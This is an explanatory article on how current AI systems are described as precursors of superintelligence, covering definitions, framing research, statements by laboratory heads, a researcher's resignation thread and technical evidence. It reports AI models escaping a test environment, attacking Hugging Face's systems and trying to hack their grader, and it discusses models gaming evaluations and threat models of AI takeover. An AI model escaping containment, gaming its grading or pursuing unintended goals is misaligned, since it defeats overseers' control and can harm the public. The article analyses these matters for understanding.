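# Presenting current AI systems as precursors of superintelligence: how the claim is made, disputed and received

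## What it means to call today's AI a precursor of superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Heads of AI companies, campaigners, researchers and politicians often describe today's AI systems as its precursors. Some are describing what they hope to build, while others are warning of an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They can also mean quite different things by calling a system a precursor.

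### Models, the frontier and general intelligence

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training instead of from rules that programmers write. During training, a procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples or goals it is given. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a model with an interface, and an agent is a model with tools and permission to carry out a task over many steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with expert advisers from more than 30 countries, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

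A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the term has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several in use, including relative capability, capability combined with danger to the public, and the amount of computation used in training. It adds that some people regard "frontier AI" as hype. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead uses a boundary that moves with the technology. Capability is the more useful criterion here because people who call today's AI a precursor usually mean the most capable current models, regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

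Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions can vary widely. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to spread the idea of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on surveys that defined "human-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a much lower standard than matching the best worker.

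Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on its breadth as well as its skill. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, recommends a scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google that rates systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" and separately classifies them as narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow. Superintelligence would be superhuman and general. Computer chess shows why skill and breadth should be judged separately. Bostrom recalls that some experts in the late 1950s thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. A special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough, and the resulting engine could only play chess.

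Current frontier models are far broader than that. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that coding agents reliably completed some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Their abilities remain uneven, and they still fall short of professionals at much ordinary work.

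### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He argued that since designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

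Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is close to Good's. It covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In a short 2009 piece for the website Edge, he wrote of an intelligence that outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain", while another version in the 2014 book refers to "many" domains. Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, notes that Bostrom concedes his preliminary definition is vague. The wording matters because machines already outdo people in many domains. A reader who goes by "many" can conclude that superintelligence is close or even present, while one who goes by "every" will not.

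### Three readings of the claim

The precursor claim, the statement that current AI systems lead to superintelligence, has at least three readings.

On the method reading, developers will build superintelligence by extending the methods behind today's systems. Good held an early version of this view. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's models are artificial neural networks. The strength of the claim depends on what counts as an extension. In its weak form, the claim is only that some present-day parts will be reused. Bostrom made this point in 2014 about the classifiers, planners and search algorithms in narrow systems, which he thought might play a role in later general ones. The strong form is that more data and computing power will be enough. Salim cites work that rejects the strong form, arguing that superintelligence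 would need a new type of model that keeps producing things both new to people and possible for them to learn from. Someone who holds the weak form could accept this and still call today's models precursors.

The timing reading is that superintelligence will come within a few years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that it could arrive "in a few thousand days". Three thousand days are a little over eight years, and Salim took the phrase to mean a decade or so. When superintelligence will arrive is a separate question from how it will be built. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that did not settle whether neural networks were the right route.

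A forecast of when AGI will arrive also leaves open how soon superintelligence would follow. The experts in Bostrom's combined survey sample gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Bostrom expected a shorter gap, comparing progress to a train that would probably rush straight through "Humanville Station".

On the research reading, today's systems or their near descendants will do the research that produces superintelligence. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. People often cite Good in support, but his intelligence explosion begins once a machine already surpasses every human at designing machines. His argument does not show that a system below that level can start the process. Popular retellings tend to blur this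 threshold. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, for instance, gives the requirement as a computer that is "sufficiently sophisticated".

There is also a large gap between AI that helps human researchers and AI that replaces them. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the field had not reached self-improving AI, though existing systems were already improving parts of their successors "with increasing autonomy" (quoted in Scientific American). Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. So the research reading, if true, makes the timing reading more likely, but a bottleneck in energy or data could still delay superintelligence. The research reading also does not require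 the method reading, because AI systems doing the research might discover a quite different method. Good allowed for this, since he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

A computer scientist who accepts only the method reading can sincerely say "Today's AI is leading to superintelligence," meaning that neural networks are the right line of work and that the goal may be fifty years off. A listener may reasonably infer two further claims. "Is leading" suggests a process well under way, and so an early date. "Today's AI" is the subject of the verb, which suggests that the systems themselves are doing the work. If the listener complains ten years later that nothing has arrived, the speaker can correctly answer that the sentence gave no date.

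The arrival claim, by contrast, is that existing systems are already superintelligent. Its best-known official form is the US government's decision to call existing AI "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate. Taken literally, the arrival claim contradicts the precursor claim, because a precursor comes before the thing it leads to. Tests of present systems can refute the arrival claim, but they can only make the precursor claim more or less likely, because it is about the future.

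### Frames, and the difference between wording and information

Communication researchers would call the precursor claim part of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what the problem is and what should be done. The standard definition comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. A text need not do all four. (Entman uses "salient" for what stands out in a text. In opinion research, and in the sections that follow, the salience of an issue is how high people rank it among the problems they care about.)

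By this definition, the statement that today's AI leads to superintelligence is an incomplete frame, because it includes neither a culprit nor a remedy. Speakers add these in opposite ways, using the same prospect as a reason for haste or for alarm. Good began his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Half a century later, Bostrom quoted Good's argument and drew from it the prospect of major existential risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that, for people alive now, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Studies of "the superintelligence frame" therefore need to specify which problem and which remedy their message contained.

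Writers can also make Good's sentence about the last invention read as a promise rather than a warning by leaving out its condition about control.

Two of Entman's examples illustrate a distinction that is central to much of the later evidence. In one, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so only the wording can explain the reversal.

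Entman's other example is a survey question about AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two versions drew attention to different considerations, both of them real.

As in the AIDS question, messages about AI nearly always differ in content as well as wording. An article that says laboratories are trying to build superintelligence reports different facts from one that says hiring software discriminates. If readers of the first article become more worried, they may be responding to its dramatic wording, or they may have learned something new. An experiment that compares the two articles measures both effects together. Giving readers the same description of the same system under two different names would come closer to isolating the effect of wording,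 but "precursor of superintelligence" is itself a prediction, so the name would still give readers some information.

A measured change of mind is therefore not evidence of manipulation if the message was accurate and relevant, and judging its accuracy requires examining the technology. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read. A count of how often newspapers print the word "superintelligence" measures newspaper coverage, not its effect on readers.

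### What would count as evidence of an effect

The most direct effect people attribute to the precursor claim is on public understanding. Evidence of this effect has to show what people believe, not just that they are more worried, since a person can worry more while understanding less. The best test would randomly assign people to messages with or without the claim, then ask them separately about method, date, who does the research and whether superintelligence already exists. Surveys without random assignment can show how common a belief is but provide little evidence of where it came from.

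The evidence of policy attention is what officials did, such as introducing bills, holding hearings, setting budgets and creating agencies, and the reasons they gave at the time. Timing alone is weak evidence that warnings about superintelligence influenced legislators, because the warnings tend to appear alongside new products and accidents that could have prompted the same actions. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of future catastrophe draws concern or policy effort away from harms that AI does now. Testing this requires measuring attention to present harms too, since attention to both could rise together.

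Finally, credibility is whether audiences believe the people who issue AI safety warnings. It differs from accuracy because audiences can misjudge which forecasters are right. The relevant evidence would be how much people trust a speaker after hearing the precursor claim, or after a predicted date passes without the predicted event. Entman noted that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks seeming less credible or not being understood. A researcher who avoids the word "superintelligence" out of caution could therefore lose an audience that has come to expect it.

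## How the claim is made: statements by laboratories, campaigners and researchers

People who call today's AI a precursor of superintelligence seldom say whether they mean that superintelligence will use the same methods, that it will arrive soon, or that today's AI will do the research that leads to it. Listeners have to infer this from the wording. Speakers tend to extend a trend line, present an accident with a current model as an early sign, or cite the share of AI research that AI now does. They also use metaphors of growth and take-off, and some put "superintelligence" in the name of an organisation.

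### Trend lines, incidents and AI's share of AI research

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if AI kept improving at its recent exponential rate, it would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He granted that the improvement might not continue, but wrote that behind the public's swings between excitement and disappointment there had been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". His argument concerns when such AI might arrive and leaves open how it would be built, because developers changed their methods several times during that increase.

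Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, comments that such progress is jagged up close and smooth only from a distance. Lockwood compares it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which people have reinterpreted so that it still holds. The comparison points to a real weakness, because if people can decide afterwards which measure counts as the trend, a slowdown in any one measure will never count against it.

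The same argument can support opposite remedies. In September 2026, Amodei called the "exponential" growth of AI a "warning sign" that the industry needed to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident as his main example of an early sign. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he argued that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment (the gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intend) could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within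 6 to 12 months such a swarm could hijack enough computers to take over the whole internet.

This argument begins with an observation and ends with a projection, which assumes that capability will grow while misalignment stays about the same. Some people in the industry dispute that assumption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed that more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time, though a lapse by such a model can do more harm. An incident used in this way supports a weak form of the method reading, in which the dangerous systems of the near future will resemble the ones companies are testing now. It does not show that those systems will be superintelligent, which Amodei's projection does not require.

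Speakers who cite AI's share of AI research are usually asserting the research reading. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models now produce most of the code at the largest AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write a coherent line. He went further in his September essay, saying that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors, and that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. In January he had said that AI was perhaps one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously.

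These claims differ greatly in strength. A laboratory could have AI write nearly all of its code while people still chose every experiment and judged every result. The share of code written by AI is therefore a definite measure of what AI does now, but it supports the claim about research only if AI also takes over the rest of the work.

### Metaphors of take-off and growth

Sam Altman's best-known statement of the claim is *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay he posted on his blog on 10 June 2025. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is AI researchers' usual word for a rapid climb to superintelligence. The singularity is the point at which technology advances faster than people can follow. Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the term with a 2005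 book, in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Altman's metaphors together mean that the process has begun and that nobody can reverse it, but he offers no measurement that could prove either assertion wrong.

The rest of the essay is more specific and contains all three readings. On method, Altman wrote that the scientific insights behind GPT-4 and o3, two OpenAI models of the time, would take the field very far. On timing, he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He expected systems that produce novel insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. On research, he wrote that existing tools would help people create better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its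 own code without human help.

"Larval" is a cautious word because a larva is not yet an adult, but it also implies that the adult will follow if nothing interferes. A week later, Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, wrote in Fortune that Altman had placed humanity past the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". This summary omits Altman's caveat about human help, so someone who read only the summary could reasonably believe that AI was already improving itself unaided.

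Another sentence lost its qualification in the same way. Altman wrote that "in some big sense" ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, then mentioned the hundreds of millions of people who relied on it. In context, this is a claim about ChatGPT's reach. Windows Central's headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful*, dropped "in some big sense". Without those words, readers can easily take the sentence as the arrival claim, that superintelligence exists today.

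Both friendly and hostile readers recognised the essay as a promise. The newsletter writer fasterplease thought Altman meant to persuade as well as inform, with a title suggesting that the effects of superintelligence would be large but manageable (*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*). The blogger thezvi saw it as an attempt to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be (*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*). Nearly 600,000 people read the essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). By June 2026 Altman had given a date, saying he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and the heads of rival companies expected it sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

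The title of Amodei's January essay uses the metaphor of adolescence, which ends in adulthood, and Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He describes humanity as maturing, whereas Altman compares the machine to a larva, but both images make the next stage seem natural. The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation shapes what companies have an incentive to build. Amodei's own September 2026 proposal to slow the rate at which models improve also assumes that people can choose the pace.

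### The word in a name

A company can associate itself with superintelligence without predicting anything. Altman described OpenAI as primarily "a superintelligence research company". Three weeks later, on 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the company's AI organisation would be called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The name covered the existing research and product teams, including people who were improving an ordinary chatbot, as well as a new laboratory for the next generation of models.

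Small companies also present current AI systems as precursors of superintelligence. Jack Clark describes a startup called Physical Superintelligence, whose research system proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. The result is striking but limited to one field.

An organisation can use a name without asserting any of the three readings. Meta could truthfully say that the name describes a goal with no date, while a customer could take it as a description of the product. A name is the hardest of the devices to check. It is also the most often repeated, because every news report about the organisation has to print it.

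### Promise, warning and forecast

When heads of laboratories say that superintelligence is coming, they are partly announcing what they intend to do. Campaigners rely on these announcements. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The preamble mentions "the coming decade" only when describing the stated goal of many leading AI companies.

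The signatories thus commit themselves to less than Altman did. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away, or needs entirely new methods, could sign without contradiction. The preamble also distinguishes innovative AI tools, which may bring health and prosperity, from the superintelligence that companies want to build alongside them. ControlAI, a London campaign group, draws a similar line in the text it asks British parliamentarians to support. It credits specialised AI with boosting growth and public services, and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Both texts describe a danger that companies are trying to create, and neither presents today's chatbots as an early form of it. This makes them easier to defend than most versions of the precursor claim. But their urgency depends largely on the companies' own promises, so a reader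 who dismisses those promises as salesmanship has reason to dismiss the warning too.

Researchers who forecast are making a claim of their own about what will happen. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. (Both remarks come from Forbes Australia's report of the lectures.)

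Hinton's remark fits the timing reading but gives no date. Christiano gives a date, but for an AI takeover rather than for superintelligence. AI systems might seize control without being superintelligent, so neither a takeover in 2029 nor the lack of one would show how close superintelligence was. His reasoning is closer to the method reading, because he traces the danger to how developers train models now.

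Laboratory employees do not fit neatly into any of these groups, because they help build the systems and some of them also campaign. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two months later, a much more junior researcher drew far more attention on his own.

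### Jacob Coxon's resignation thread

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pretraining work aims to make models more capable, though ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. He had joined Anthropic only in July, partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*.

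His thread has seven posts. The table separates his claims about the present and recent past from those about the future. In the fifth post, "alignment" means making AI systems pursue what people intend.

| Post | Present and recent past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has resigned. OpenAI and Anthropic are behaving irresponsibly and racing each other. | The race leads to superintelligence that improves itself. |
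| 2 | Progress is visible in hacking, in research and in gaining power and resources, and it is not slowing. | The systems will "soon" be superhuman, able to hack anything and transform any field overnight. |
| 3 | The people building AI sincerely fear it, and many are franker in private than in the press. No other human activity is as dangerous. | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He reports this as the builders' belief. |
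| 4 | Many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes. Anthropic's staff have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly. | |
| 5 | A private company has no business launching this gamble. | Hurrying through alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. |
| 6 | The Hugging Face attack made agreements between US laboratories more feasible. Efforts to prevent a global race are not on track. | Preventing one may require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. |
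| 7 | Researchers at the laboratories should consider calling for different conditions. | They may find themselves starting to train a superintelligent system that nobody understands. |

Most of the left-hand column is about people and companies. Coxon says little about present AI systems beyond the progress in the second post and the attack in the sixth, and gives no measurement of either. His evidence is testimony about what colleagues believe and say in private, which only colleagues can confirm or deny.

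The thread also moves quickly between the readings. Coxon wrote, "These will soon be superhuman systems". The word "these" expresses the method reading, because it presents future superhuman systems as a later stage of today's technology. "Soon" expresses the timing reading. "Self-improving" resembles the research reading, but it describes the system at the end of the race and leaves open how much of the research today's AI is doing. The only date in the thread, the end of the decade, is part of a belief he attributes to other people.

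The Associated Press (AP) reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably counts views, which can include several by the same person. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million views for the first post a day after it appeared, and the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) gave 169 million by 13 September. Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views. By Lichtenberg's figures, Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

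All three men gave much the same warning, so its content cannot explain the difference. Lichtenberg points to the public mood, which had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. He also cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence that the warning is true or false. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects puts more weight on the fact that "fear sells". According to paddo, the decisive factor was that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. The thread also had some help from the Wall Street Journal, which published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. A single case is not enough to separate these causes.

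The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that also has an entry for the resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The monitor classifies it as an AI incident or hazard, so a researcher who measured harm by counting the monitor's entries would include at least one warning about the future.

### The replies from Anthropic

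Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, giving this as his personal view. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

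Hubinger was in a good position to know whether there was a plan at the time he said it was missing. His probability is a judgment about the future, and he offered no calculation for it. It also covers a different period from the one in Coxon's thread. "By the end of the decade" leaves about four years, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036.

Retellings altered both points. The summary at the top of paddo's post gives Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction as over 10% "this decade", less than half the period he gave. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic was "not on a path to finding" a plan, a firmer statement than Hubinger's "not clearly on track". Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. Hubinger's estimate is considerably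 more pessimistic, because the survey question had no time limit.

Other colleagues supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He relied more on present systems than Coxon had, as Nolan reports. Marks wrote that models from more than one developer had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments", and that researchers had only methods that nudge AI towards better behaviour. Readers can check the claim about hacking against the companies' own disclosures.

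Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. In an interview broadcast the same day and reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. That remark fits Coxon's third post, about executives who sound calmer in public than in private.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* had appeared the day before. It opens with two of Coxon's concerns, self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack, but proposes a milder remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and proposed coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide.

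Amodei's case for slowing down depends on a version of the precursor claim. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI safely. That is true only if later, more dangerous systems resemble current ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. If superintelligence came from a quite different method, the time gained by slowing down would be much less useful.

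Amodei was also less willing than Hubinger to give a number. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, rejected the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The two positions are compatible, since Hubinger can estimate the risk from how he expects people to behave while accepting Amodei's point that they could behave differently. But 10% sounds like a property of the technology, and people are more likely to repeat the figure than the assumptions behind it.

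### Counting words and measuring effects

Famous statements about AI are a poor guide to how people usually talk about it, because striking wording helped make them famous. Content analysis addresses this by applying the same coding rules to every text in a defined collection. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017) applied the method to thirty years of New York Times articles, up to 2016. Paid crowd workers rated paragraphs that mentioned AI for optimism, pessimism and particular hopes and fears. Coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. The study coded themes, so it does not show how often journalists wrote "AGI" or "superintelligence", and its data end six years before ChatGPT was released.

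Karpf, by contrast, regularly dissects the manifestos of technology executives. This kind of close reading can reveal an assumption that a word count would miss, such as the idea that the industry should set its own pace. However, it has no sample and no second coder, so it cannot establish how common the assumption is.

Neither method measures what readers come to believe, although Fast and Horvitz put "public perception" in their title. The counts on X give slightly more direct evidence of how readers responded. Paddo reports that Coxon's first post had 790,000 likes by 13 September, fewer than one for every two hundred views. Some of the people who liked it may have concluded that superintelligence already exists, and others that it is ten years away. Others may have liked it because they admired him for quitting his job.

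## Whether the technical evidence supports the claim

Each of the three readings of the precursor claim is the conclusion of an argument, and people who make the claim usually leave out most of the steps. Measurements of current AI systems can support the early premises of each argument, but the last premise is always about systems that do not exist yet, and the evidence for it is thin.

### The method reading

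The claim that developers will build superintelligence by extending today's methods rests on three premises:

1. Today's methods have produced systems with broad abilities that are still growing.
2. Extending those methods will keep adding abilities.
3. The methods have no ceiling below superintelligence.

The results of 2026 strongly support the premise about present abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google DeepMind researchers of how AI might develop beyond human level, lists several of them. One is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had used to derive many results about which problems are hard. The survey lists candidate refutations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported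 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Another AI result is a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage. The proof was formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AI also proved that solutions to the equations for a fluid under an outside force can become infinite in a finite time. In software, AI agents translated the 500,000-line Bun project into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

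These results count heavily against the view that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. In each case, a machine can check the work. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, translated code passes or fails its tests, and a security hole either lets an attacker in or does not. Developers can train a system very hard on such tasks because every attempt gets a reliable score. Scientific American describes an early example, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, with no data from human games. There is no rule for deciding whether a research programme was worth starting, as there is for deciding who won a game of Go. The evidence of broad ability is therefore much better for checkable work than for other intellectual work.

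The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the premise that extending current systems will keep adding abilities. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is possible, he writes, it is "many, many key technical innovations away", and scaling large language models will not be nearly enough. He adds that many impressive AI systems, including those that play games, study proteins and drive cars, have very little to do with language models. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers regard the language-model approach as a dead end and want new architectures.

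This objection counts against the strong form of the method reading, which holds that more data and computing power are enough. It counts less against the weak form, because developers have not relied on size alone. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of the dispute is about what counts as new, since Newport could fairly call reasoning one of the missing innovations and a developer could just as fairly call it an extension of the old method.

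The machine-checked refutation that Fortnow describes somewhat weakens Newport's case. It came in October, a month after Newport wrote, and was original work of high quality. But Newport had not denied that language models could do such work. He wrote that important pieces were missing without naming them, so his objection is hard to refute with anything short of superintelligence itself. He is right that no laboratory has published a recipe for it.

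There is no direct evidence for or against a ceiling. Researchers use "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. According to Genewein and colleagues, these formulas have predicted well over limited ranges, but simple versions sometimes break down, and the current approach may reach natural limits by the end of the decade. Scaling is also only one of the four routes to superintelligence they discuss, along with a change of paradigm, large collectives of AI agents working together, and recursive improvement. A change of paradigm would falsify the strong form of the method reading, but the weak form might still hold, depending on how much of the current approach the new systems kept.

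*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, raises a more basic objection by calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If this is right, all three readings fail, because there is no definite thing for today's AI to lead to. Genewein and colleagues offer a more definite meaning, defining superintelligence as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of people. In principle, someone could test that by giving the system and a large company the same work. But this standard is much higher than outperforming the best individual, so people using the two standards could disagree about whether the same machine was superintelligent.

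### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known warning about superintelligence uses the method reading in an unusual way. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not design their inner workings, so nobody can specify or reliably inspect what a system ends up pursuing.
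2. Training that rewards success produces systems that pursue goals persistently, and those goals will differ from the intended ones in ways that nobody can foresee.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.

They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die.

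This statement is conditional. It requires only that superintelligence, whenever it comes, comes from methods similar enough to today's for the steps about training to hold. It sets no date and does not require that more computing power will be enough. A reader could agree with Newport that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence and still accept every step of the book's argument, but would no longer see it as urgent.

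The Hugging Face attack bears on the step about goals, because agents that OpenAI had trained to succeed pursued something their developers had not intended. Newport attributes the same event to negligence. In his account, OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it in a poorly secured environment, much as if a company had sent experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Both explanations could be true of this attack. They differ on whether ordinary care would be enough with a far more capable system, and an attack by current models cannot settle that.

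Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the step about stopping it. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, and argue that more capability need not bring more power. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today's but people and organisations still control it, and controlling it makes up a growing share of human work. They do not think keeping control requires drastic policy or technical breakthroughs.

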